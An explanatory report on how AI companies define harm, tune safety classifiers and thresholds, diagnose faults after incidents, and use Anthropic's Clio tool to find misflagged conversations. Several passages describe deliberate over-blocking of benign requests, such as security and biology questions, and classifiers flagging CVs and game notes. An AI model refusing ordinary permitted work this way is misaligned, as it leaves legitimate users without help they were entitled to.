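# Using deployment outcomes and incident data to correct how AI systems apply harm concepts

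## How AI systems draw the line around harm and learn from use

Companies that offer AI models to the public limit what people can do with them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, write rules about harmful use, train their models to follow those rules, and run separate software that looks for requests that break them. They keep changing all three after release because people use the models in ways nobody tried beforehand, and some of that use has bad results.

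Each of these measures needs some notion of what harm is. A system's *harm concept* is what the company intends the system to count as harmful, which it specifies through policy text, examples and training. The *application* of that concept is the system's judgement about whether a particular request, answer or account falls under it. A system can misapply a sensible concept, for example by mistaking chemistry homework for a dangerous question.

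### One request and the layers it meets

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, includes the example of a user who asks which common household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. A poisoner could use the answer, but so could anyone who keeps bleach at home and wants to avoid making the gas by accident.

Drawing the line around harm starts with a written policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to use its products to design or produce chemical weapons, their precursors and other dangerous materials. This rule is about how people use the products, and the chemicals question comes without a stated use, so the policy alone doesn't settle the case. Such policies are based on fairly informal judgments. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), staff consider physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well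 as harm to individual autonomy, and ask how likely and how widespread misuse would be. Outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety then test the policies against difficult prompts. OpenAI has usage policies for the people who use its products and a separate public document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave.

The model's own training also shapes where it draws the line. Claude usually cannot check who is asking or why, so Anthropic wants it to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most of the senders are probably curious or worried about safety. The facts are easy to find elsewhere, and a warning about what not to mix gives a would-be poisoner little help, so Anthropic concludes that Claude can probably answer.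 It wants Claude to be more hesitant about giving detailed step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, though much of the chemistry would be the same.

The share of users who mean ill is only one factor in such cases. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could do harm with them, and to carry out others even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible damage is small or the benefit to the rest is large. It also tells Claude not to act as if it were the last line of defence, since there are other safeguards.

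One of those is the *classifier*, a separate model that scores requests or answers for a particular kind of harm and triggers a response when the score passes a set level, the *threshold*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company makes one for Claude Fable 5, among its most capable models. Staff write a *classifier constitution*, a set of rules on allowed and restricted content, then develop training data from it and train the classifier on that data. A classifier tuned narrowly to weapons production would probably let the chemicals question through, but one with a wide *safety margin* might well flag it. The safety margin is a band of probably benign requests that the company blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

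The safety margin can be very wide. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity uses into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points), low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses such as debugging. "Dual-use" work serves attackers and defenders alike. A hired tester and a criminal may type the same words. They differ in who they are and what they are authorised to do, which a classifier that reads only the text can seldom establish. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block the high-risk group until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust, and to block a large fraction of the low-risk group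 as a safety margin. In June 2026, SC Media relayed a complaint from the security specialist Matt Suiche that even asking the model to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

Flagging a request and choosing how to respond to it are separate decisions. Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that the model receives along with the user's message, or it can stop the answer altogether. With Fable 5 it uses a *fallback*, sending the flagged request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Someone whose innocent question triggers the biology classifier may therefore still get a good answer. Anthropic can also act against the account, with anything from a warning to termination, but it treats this separately from blocking a request. Under its usage policy, meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

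OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff review conversations flagged for possible violence. They read each conversation alongside its surrounding context and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer investigation, or find a violation, in which case OpenAI aims to ban the user immediately. The company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. Human reviewers therefore also apply thresholds, and a conversation can meet the threshold for a ban without meeting the one for a police report.

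### Counting the errors

Engineers describe a classifier's mistakes with a few standard measures. In an invented example, a classifier receives 100,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful requests and also flags 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,900 | 98,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

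The 1,000 harmless requests the classifier flagged are *false positives*, and the 10 harmful ones it missed are *false negatives*. *Recall* is the share of harmful requests the classifier catches, 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests the classifier flags, 1,000 out of 99,900, or about 1%.

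A classifier can thus wrongly flag only one harmless request in a hundred and still be wrong in eleven of every twelve flags it raises, because harmful requests are rare. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were harmful and the classifier kept the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would rise to about 48%. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A stricter threshold might cut the false positives to 500 and catch only 80 of the original 100 harmful requests, raising precision to about 14% but lowering recall to 80%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the ten extra misses are, which the table doesn't show.

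Published figures from live systems are usually less detailed than this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested classifiers on Claude, reports that they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses the refusal rate in the first week after deployment. When harm is rare, the refusal rate is close to the false-positive rate (1.09% against 1.00% in the invented case), so it is a reasonable substitute. But someone still has to read and label the conversations to find out which of the 19 refusals were mistakes.

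### Labels and outcomes

All of these measures depend on every request being correctly labeled "harmful" or "harmless". A person, or a model following a person's instructions, assigns the labels by applying a harm concept to each case. If that concept is flawed, a system can score very well on these measures without reliably telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic has described false positives in two ways, and the choice between them can change a classifier's measured precision. In its account of Fable 5.1, a later version of the model, Anthropic describes them as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Its post on the cybersecurity safeguards describes them as blocks on genuinely benign prompts and includes blocks inside the safety margin. Whether those blocks are errors under the first description is arguable, because the company drew the margin on purpose. Suppose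 that 600 of the 1,000 harmless requests in the table lay inside such a margin. Someone who counted those blocks as intended would find 690 correct flags out of 1,090 and report a precision of 63% for the same classifier and requests, where the table gives 8%.

The difficulty is sharper with dual-use work. In August 2026 Anthropic was still sending toxicology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model. When this happened to an honest toxicologist, the classifier had followed its rules, so the company would count the case as a success, while the toxicologist would call it an error. Counting more cases would not settle who was right. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that what it means for a model to be "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and on value-laden decisions, which greater intelligence in the model does not supply.

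Labels also depend on how much the labeller reads, because the right label for a message can change with its context. OpenAI notes that a message may seem harmless on its own but be part of a pattern, within a long conversation or across several, that suggests something worse.

A label also differs from an *outcome*, which is what happened in the world after the system acted. Anthropic has described banning an account whose user was trying to build tools to collect leaked passwords for security cameras and break into the cameras. The label, misuse, is hard to dispute, but the outcome is unknown because the company could not tell whether the user ever used the tools. A known outcome can also leave the right label uncertain. An answer about household chemicals that every layer allowed, for good reasons, might reach the one user in a thousand who goes on to hurt somebody. The injury would be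 an outcome, but someone would still have to argue that it showed the request deserved a different label.

### From signal to revision

Both companies say they revise their rules and systems based on what they learn from use, and the process has roughly five steps. Suppose several teachers complain that a classifier keeps blocking their questions about storing cleaning products. These complaints are the signal. Staff investigate by looking for what the blocked requests have in common, then diagnose which part of the system is at fault. The classifier constitution may restrict too much, the classifier may misapply a sound rule, the threshold may be too low, or the system may refuse when a short warning would do. Staff revise the faulty part, then check whether the change worked and whether harmful requests now get through, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology classifier in 2026.

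Four kinds of signal prompt these corrections. In usage analysis, a company groups large numbers of conversations by topic to see how people use a model. In misuse reports and incident reviews, investigators reconstruct particular cases in which someone tried to use a model to do harm, or in which harm occurred or nearly did. Appeals come from users who think they were blocked or banned by mistake. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* to reverse an enforcement action if the user's appeal succeeds. Observed outcomes are the actual consequences of a model's use, when anyone can learn of them.

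Evidence from use can lead a developer to tighten or loosen a rule. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks after the company saw such misuse, and relaxed a broad ban on political content after users objected that it hindered legitimate work. A later revision, in force since 12 November 2026, responded partly to misuse patterns from the preceding year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026). Some of the changes only put in writing rules that Anthropic was already applying. The policy text can therefore lag behind the concept of harm in use, and outsiders who read only the text may misjudge what changed and when.

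OpenAI publishes a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and uses it to find where a model's behaviour conflicts with the document. Because the scenarios test for agreement with the Model Spec, a model could pass all of them even if the Model Spec's line around harm were in the wrong place. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the document, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document, but the conflict alone doesn't show which one should change.

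When evidence from use shows that something went wrong, such as a run of complaints from teachers or an injury that followed a permitted answer, staff have to decide whether the definition of harm was itself wrong. They can move a threshold, retrain a classifier or replace a refusal with a fallback, but none of these changes the definition.

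## Which part was wrong: the definition, the judgement, the threshold or the response

To judge whether their definition of harm was wrong, staff need an idea of harm that doesn't come from that definition. Philosophers offer several, which give different results in common situations with AI models, such as when a model gives an answer the user could have found elsewhere.

### What harm is

Most of the debate starts from the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) gives a more exact version, on which an event is harmful overall for someone if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. The closest world is the one most like the actual world apart from lacking the event. A thief who takes your bicycle harms you because you would otherwise still have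 it.

The counterfactual account gives a questionable answer when a second cause would have produced the same harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) repeats an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on the counterfactual account it did him no harm. Philosophers call this *preemption*. Something similar happens when a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner what he would have found with a search engine a minute later. Anthropic partly accepts the counterfactual reasoning. It wants Claude to weigh the counterfactual impact of its actions, for instance when a request involves freely available information, along with the probability and severity of harm. Many people would still say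 that the chatbot had a part in the poisoning.

*Omission* causes the opposite problem. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, when Batman seems only to have failed to do him a favour. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season, keeping them does look like a harm. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips, which American waiters depend on and many European waiters don't expect. So whether a model that won't explain a drug's side effects harms the user or merely fails to help depends partly on what the user could reasonably expect of it.

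Hanna defends the counterfactual account against both objections. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) presents a newer and more sweeping objection from Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student in philosophy. He argues that the account fails in most standard cases of harm, because it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he would not have been. If Wingårdh is right, when an incident reviewer asks what would have happened otherwise, there may often be no answer for further investigation to find.

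The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg approached harm by asking when the state may interfere with what people do. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, defends a version of his answer. Feinberg distinguished harm as a setback to someone's interests, the things in which they have a stake, from harm as a wrong done to them. For this purpose, he counted only wrongful setbacks to interests as harms. He noted that nature and bad luck can block an interest, but only people can "invade" one. A hangover sets back your interests, but nobody has wronged you. If someone's sneeze knocks over a very frail person, the fall sets back that person's interests, but the person who sneezed hasn't wronged them.

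Feinberg's account handles preemption better. Ransomware wrongs its victims and sets back their interests even if another gang would have attacked them the next day. But anyone applying the account must first decide what counts as a wrong, which is a moral question. Cohen thinks this is an advantage, because people can reason by analogy from clear cases to unclear ones, and the vagueness means they have to do the moral work before they interfere with anyone. What counts as a setback is also somewhat vague. If Sue is drowning and a man in a boat turns away, he has set back her interests if the starting point is Sue on dry land, but not if it is Sue already in the water.

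Some philosophers hold that merely putting someone at risk can harm them. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Most people think Beth wronged Adam, but it is harder to say whether she harmed him. Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that risks one person intentionally imposes on another without consent can be harms as well as wrongs. Bowen (2022), in *But You Could Have Hurt Me!*, replies that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases, so if it matters morally, it must matter for some other reason. Almost everything people do also puts someone at slight risk, so if every risk were a harm, people would be harming one another constantly.

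Whether risk is itself a harm affects what an AI company can learn from outcomes. Suppose a model gives detailed instructions for a nerve agent to someone who loses interest and closes the window. If risk is a harm, then a harm occurred that won't appear in any injury record. If Bowen is right, no harm occurred, but the company may still have good reason to block the answer next time.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

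Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula. Someone takes an action *a* in circumstances *x*, and the outcome is *y*. To find the harm, compare this with a *default action*, *ā*, such as giving no treatment:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here *y\** is an outcome that the default action might have had, and P is the probability that it would have had that outcome, given what actually happened. U is how well off the person is. For each outcome that would have been better than the real one, the formula multiplies the loss by that outcome's probability, then adds up the results. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero, so they cannot cancel out a harm.

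Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival scores 1 and death scores 0. If neither treatment's effect depends on how the patient would have fared untreated, 100 patients on each treatment divide up as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
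| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments save 80 patients out of 100. But treatment 1 kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, so its expected harm is 0. Out of every 100 patients given treatment 2, 10 die who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. For a particular patient who died after treatment 2, the harm is 0.5, because the patient had an even chance of surviving without it.

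The hospital's records would show only 80 survivors and 20 deaths for each treatment, not the four rows. Even a trial with an untreated group, which would reveal the 50% death rate, wouldn't establish how much harm treatment 2 does. The same totals fit a treatment that kills only people who would have died anyway, with a harm of 0, and one that kills only people who would have lived, with a harm of 0.2. To get 0.1, someone has to know or assume how the drug works. Similarly, a list of injuries that followed conversations with a chatbot doesn't become evidence of harm by the chatbot until someone compares it with what would have happened without those conversations.

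*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies the idea to software that helps human experts classify things. It counts a harm only where the expert would have been right without the software. If doctors using such a tool get 100 diagnoses wrong, and would have got 90 of those wrong anyway, the tool harmed at most 10 patients.

The choice of default can determine in advance whether an action counts as harmful. Beckers and colleagues object to the formula with the case of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. Following the guidelines is the obvious default, and the doctor did exactly that, so the formula gives a harm of zero even though the prescription plainly harmed the patient. Reviewers of an AI incident would make the same mistake if they took "the model follows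 its rules" as the default, because no answer that followed the rules could then count as harmful. If they took "the model refuses" as the default, they would have reason to suspect every answer that preceded an injury.

Beckers and colleagues propose a default *level* of wellbeing instead. On their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative could have led to a better one. Their test for causation may hold some facts fixed. Batman would have lived if he had not had a heart attack and the cannonball had still not killed him, so the heart attack caused his death. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the definition to amounts of harm. A waiter whose tip is worth 0.01 to him, when the largest amount in the comparison is worth 0.05, suffers a harm of 0.04. Richens and colleagues answer that the Beckers definition counts some harmless actions as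 harmful and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. They deal with preemption by measuring an action's direct effect separately from its total effect, and they concede that someone has to choose between the two. A thief who takes one dollar, and so scares off a second thief who wanted two, has done direct harm but no harm in total.

### Five faults that can lead to the same injury

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to work out from a woman's public photos which neighbourhood she has moved to. She is his former partner and moved to get away from him. The chatbot tells him, and he goes there and attacks her. He wouldn't have found her otherwise, so the answer left her worse off. The company could have made any of five mistakes.

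The policy may have a *missing or misdrawn category*. For example, it might forbid planting spyware on someone's phone but have no rule about inferring an address from photos. To test for this, staff can give the request and the written rules to several careful people who don't know what happened afterwards, and ask them only what the rules require. If they agree that the rules allowed the request, the system applied them correctly, and any mistake lies in the category. If they can't agree, the category is too vague, which is also a fault in the definition. A category can also be too wide, for example if it stops a journalist from checking where a photo was taken.

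A model's good judgement can hide this fault. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and wants Claude to find the best action in situations that rules fail to anticipate (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026). If a model declines the man's request without any rule against it, the woman is protected but the policy still has the gap, and a classifier trained on that policy might let the next such request through.

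In the second version, the policy does forbid locating a private person without consent, but the system *misjudged the case*, mistaking the man for someone playing an online game of guessing where photos were taken. The careful readers agree that the rules forbid the request, while the system scored it as harmless. Staff can also reword the request without changing what the man is asking for. If replacing "this woman" with "my friend" changes the score a lot, the system is reacting to the wording. The readers must see only the information the system had, because the man's earlier conversations might make the case obvious to them when the system had only three photos and a polite question.

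A *badly set threshold* may be the problem when the classifier gives a harmful request a high score that still falls short of the level for blocking. Suppose the man's message scored 0.74 and the company blocks only at 0.80. Staff can check how other requests score. If 90% of the harmful requests in a labelled sample score above 0.70 and only 1% of the harmless ones do, a lower threshold would probably have caught this request while blocking few harmless ones. If a third of the photo-game players also score above 0.70, lowering the threshold would mostly block players, and the main problem is that the classifier gives both groups similar scores. A near miss alone doesn't show that the threshold was wrong, since any threshold lets some harmful requests through and the company may have knowingly accepted that number.

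The system can also judge correctly, at a sensible threshold, and then do the wrong thing. Perhaps it flagged the man's request and passed it to a weaker fallback model, which recognised the neighbourhood just as easily. A fallback makes sense when the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, which is why Anthropic uses one in biology, but many models can read a street sign. To test for an *ill-chosen response*, staff keep the judgement as it was, substitute another response, and ask what would have followed. They also need to consider responses that the system didn't already have.

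Beckers and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to show that judging a response depends on which alternatives were available. The car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the crash would have. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, hitting the fence was the better choice. But Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, hitting the fence was not the best choice. Similar questions arise when a company bans a user without calling the police, as OpenAI did months before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. However, a disagreement about when to call the police can be about the threshold as much as the response.

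### A broken pipeline: Discord's bans

The remaining fault lies in the *pipeline*, the software and handovers that put a judgement into effect for a user. Even when every judgement is correct, the pipeline may fail to carry it out. In the example, the classifier might have marked the request for refusal, but a faulty update let any message with photos skip the refusal step. Comparing the log of decisions with the log of what the system then did tests for this fault.

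Discord, a chat platform, had a fault of this kind in 2026. The company compares uploaded images with known harmful material. In July users began to complain that it had banned them for posting harmless pictures with grids in them, such as chessboards and the inventory screen of the game Minecraft. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes a statement in which Discord said that such matching can produce false positives, so staff always review flagged content before the company acts. The system is supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The bug also prevented the system from lifting the ban automatically, so the ban stayed in place after staff had cleared the account. Discord said the bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May until early July and another 200 in one weekend.

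Discord's matching software misjudged benign images, such as a chessboard, but a bug in the response turned those mistakes into bans. The headline of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) describes a moderation system that wrongly banned people over benign images. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) calls it hard to imagine that a reviewer decided a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. By Discord's account, no reviewer made that decision. The company had expected false matches and had a step to catch them. Without the bug, they would only have paused each user's uploads. Redefining prohibited material or raising the threshold might have reduced the number of bans, but with the bug in place, the next person with a false match would still have lost an account.

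A routine search for accounts that staff had cleared but the system still banned would have found the problem in May. Discord admitted that it should have caught the bug sooner, and a week of public complaints seems to have brought it to light. Outsiders have only Discord's explanation of the cause. The company also said that it had restored every affected account, but Windows Central reports that a note users attached to the company's post disputes this.

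### From one harmful event to a wrong concept

After an attack like the one on the woman, critics may say that the system's concept of harm was plainly wrong. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The woman suffered a harm.
2. She would have escaped it if the system had treated the man's request as harmful.
3. The system answered because its harm concept did not cover the request.
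4. A sound harm concept would have covered the request.

Therefore the system's harm concept was wrong.

Nobody would dispute that the attack was a harm, but it would be debatable whether any harm had occurred if the man had driven to the neighbourhood and turned back. It is usually much less certain than in this example that the woman would have escaped the attack if the AI had treated his request as harmful, since he might have asked a friend or another chatbot. Treating the request as harmful also protects her only if the response works, and the fallback response did not work.

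The claim about why the system answered is true if the category was missing, and false if the system misjudged the case, set its threshold too high, chose a useless response or lost the decision before acting on it. The woman's injuries are the same under all five faults, so they can't show which one occurred.

Even if the concept did allow the request, that may have been the right result. If nearly everyone who asks where a photo comes from is playing a game or checking the news, a sound harm concept might allow the question, much as Anthropic's reasoning allows the one about household chemicals. Anyone who disagrees has to argue about how much the answer benefits the others and how much risk to her is too much, and probably no record of consequences could settle that alone.

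The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the underlying problem early in the twentieth century. As Gillies explains, Duhem held that a physics experiment can refute only a whole set of theories, never a single hypothesis in isolation. To predict anything, a physicist has to combine the hypothesis with others, for instance about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but the physicist can't tell which by logic alone. W. V. Quine later made a similar claim about knowledge in general. The two claims are often called the Duhem–Quine thesis, though Gillies argues that they differ.

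The prediction that requests like the man's won't lead to attacks depends on at least six assumptions: the category is sound, the system applies it correctly, the threshold is right, the response works, the pipeline carries it out, and the company is right about who sends such requests and what else they could do. The attack shows at most that one or more of these is false. That leaves 63 possible combinations of true and false assumptions, and the category is sound in 31 of them. In practice the attack shows even less, because even if all six were true, the company would predict only that attacks are rare.

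### How the blame can narrow

Anyone with a position to defend could use this logic. A company could blame every bad outcome on a bug and never change its policy, while a critic could blame the policy for every bug. Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that a hypothesis can be logically compatible with the evidence and still be unreasonable to hold. He takes this from Duhem himself, who wrote that some opinions are "perfectly unreasonable" even though they involve no contradiction.

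It usually takes a pattern across many cases to show that an excuse, such as a software bug, is unreasonable. Suppose staff find 50 conversations in which the chatbot helped someone locate a person who was hiding from them. Careful readers decide that the written rules allowed 41 of the requests. Of the other nine, the classifier scored six just under the threshold and two near zero, and it flagged one that went through anyway. Any one of these cases alone could have pointed to almost any layer. Together they point strongly to the category's definition, because a software bug would not selectively affect requests that the rules allow.

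Patterns can also be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the example of children who spend a lot of time playing violent video games and are also aggressive in the playground. The games might make them aggressive, aggressive children might prefer such games, or something else such as bullying might cause both. Likewise, if reports of stalking rise after a company changes its policy on photos, the cause may be the new policy, a growing number of users, or a news story that led more victims to come forward. The 50 conversations are also only the ones that staff heard about, and nobody knows what people would have done if the system had not blocked their requests.

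A more direct method is to change one layer and keep the others fixed. Staff can replay the 50 requests, mixed with several thousand ordinary ones, through a copy of the system in which only the threshold is lower. If this catches the six near misses but the 41 still pass, the threshold accounts for a small part of the problem. Staff can then restore the threshold and change only the response, or repair only the step that failed to act on the flag.

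The category is the hardest layer to change without affecting the others. When a company generates a classifier's training data from its written rules, as Anthropic does with its classifier constitutions, changing a rule requires generating new data and retraining the classifier. That changes how the classifier judges other requests, and a score of 0.80 may no longer mean what it did. If the results improve, either the new rule or better training could be the cause. Staff can separate the two by having people apply the new rule to the old cases before retraining the classifier. If those people still allow most of the 41, the new wording still doesn't cover the cases it was meant to.

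A replay shows how the system would have responded, but not what the man would have done next. To learn that, a company would have to give the new version to a random group of users and compare what happened to the people around them with what happened to the people around other users. Attacks are rare and companies seldom hear about them, so the trial would need a huge number of users and a way to follow up with people who may never have used the product.

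### Whether the score measures harm

Replays also depend on the scores and labels staff use to judge success. Psychologists have long worried about *construct validity*, which is whether a score measures the concept it is named after. A test of "mathematical ability" with long, difficult instructions may mostly measure reading, even if its results are consistent from week to week.

A classifier can have the same problem. Suppose a company trains a violence classifier on conversations that staff labelled in a hurry, mostly by looking for weapons and threats. It catches 95% of the conversations labelled "violent". Someone then tests it on 200 passages from crime novels and 200 calm messages that experienced investigators wrote in imitation of people planning an attack, without mentioning weapons. It flags 150 of the novel passages and 20 of the messages. The classifier has learned to detect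 violent vocabulary, and the original test couldn't reveal this because its labels had the same weakness.

To look for such a mismatch, evaluators can check whether the examples cover the whole concept, including quiet planning, and whether the score agrees with an independent judgement, such as an investigator's reading of the complete case. They can also check whether the score stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the genre of a story, and whether high scores are followed by more harm than low ones, where the outcomes can be known. A classifier may do well on one of these checks and badly on another, which helps to show what it is measuring. Discord's matching software measured how closely an image resembled known harmful material. A harmless picture of a chessboard could score high, which is a reason to have a person look at the image before anyone loses an account.

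These checks are unusually difficult because the word "harm" covers so much. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* lists likelihood, scale, duration, causality and the technology's own contribution among the factors the company considers. A classifier that reads a single message has little evidence about most of them. It may estimate quite well whether the text falls into a forbidden category but give almost no indication of whether an answer would leave anyone worse off. For a recipe that is already on a hundred websites, the probability that the text is in a forbidden category could be near 1, and the probability that an answer would leave anyone worse off could be near 0. A company that calls both probabilities a "harm score" could tighten its rules and lower the score without protecting anyone.

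## Usage analysis that protects privacy

A company can look for mistakes in its classifiers without waiting for an injury or a complaint by searching ordinary conversations for harmless topics that the classifiers keep flagging and worrying ones that they let through. But people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and they send millions of messages a day, more than staff could read. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), a tool that uses a model to read the conversations and shows most staff only descriptions of large groups of them.

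### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that first records features, called facets, of each conversation in a random sample. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, such as what the user wanted, Claude reads the conversation and answers a set question in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. In one example from a public dataset, a user asks why their crew in a Roblox game would want ranked matches only while the top crews are online. The tool places that conversation in a group about competitive gaming strategies and rankings.

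To form such groups, a second program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an *embedding*, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It places *k* centre points among them, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps. There may be thousands of clusters, but Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because a spammer could use it to work out how much coordinated traffic would go unnoticed.

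Claude then reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a title and description that show what sets the cluster apart. The software discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. As a last check, Claude reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. It also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from a broad category like "writing assistance" to a narrow one like writing dark comedies. The researchers estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

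To test the privacy protections, the researchers had a model grade text on a scale from 1 (points to an individual or small group) to 5 (could be about anyone). In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals scored 1 or 2. After the first summaries, about 1.5% did, and every cluster description scored 4 or 5. The model also graded 1,237 test passages, where the researchers had planted invented private details in roughly half, and was correct on about 98% of them.

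When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains. This version also has no minimum cluster size and skips the final privacy check. In September 2024 it found a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, so a classifier that read them one at a time would have had no basis for flagging them. Staff investigated the accounts and removed them. Anthropic said that it did not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster.

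### Tests with known answers

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, because nobody knows the true mix of topics in a million real ones. Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 broad topics such as financial planning. Clio summarised the conversations, grouped them into small clusters, and assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

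Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set, about subjects such as making illegal drugs, so Clio was somewhat less reliable on the topics that matter most for safety. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which affected both the test conversations and the sorting, and partly to overlap between the categories. Both figures measure sorting by topic, and a system could sort perfectly without distinguishing a dangerous drug question from a harmless one. Claude also wrote the conversations it sorted, which may have made them tidier than real ones.

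People also checked Claude's summaries of a sample of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The mistakes came mainly in long conversations on several subjects, where Claude sometimes left out requests and typically kept the more harmful ones. Someone who read only the summary might think the conversation was more harmful than it was.

### Where Clio and the classifiers disagreed

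Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each of 500,000 conversations a *concern score* from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (in need of immediate review). For each cluster, the researchers compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which means that the concern scores account for about half (0.71²) of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

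The other half includes some odd mistakes. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal information and Anthropic bans the tracking of individuals. They also flagged people choosing a profile picture and ordinary programming questions that involved security or networks. Dungeons & Dragons players were flagged too, apparently because their notes on swords, hit points and extra fire damage looked like violence.

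Claude rated other clusters as more concerning than the classifiers did. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation of it. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of these users may not have received anything harmful, since the model can refuse a request that a classifier misses.

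Anthropic wrote in *Clio* (2024), a post for general readers, that highlighting false alarms helped its systems flag only real violations. It gave no flag rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how much the systems improved, or whether staff rewrote a rule, retrained a classifier or moved a threshold.

Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's concern score as the truth for the comparison. But when two models disagree about a cluster, a person has to decide which is right. This is easy for the CVs, because hardly anyone thinks that asking for help with your own CV is harmful. The novel is harder to judge. Many of the unflagged conversations should probably have been flagged under Anthropic's policy at the time, which prohibited sexually explicit content, but a novelist might answer that the flagged ones were the mistakes.

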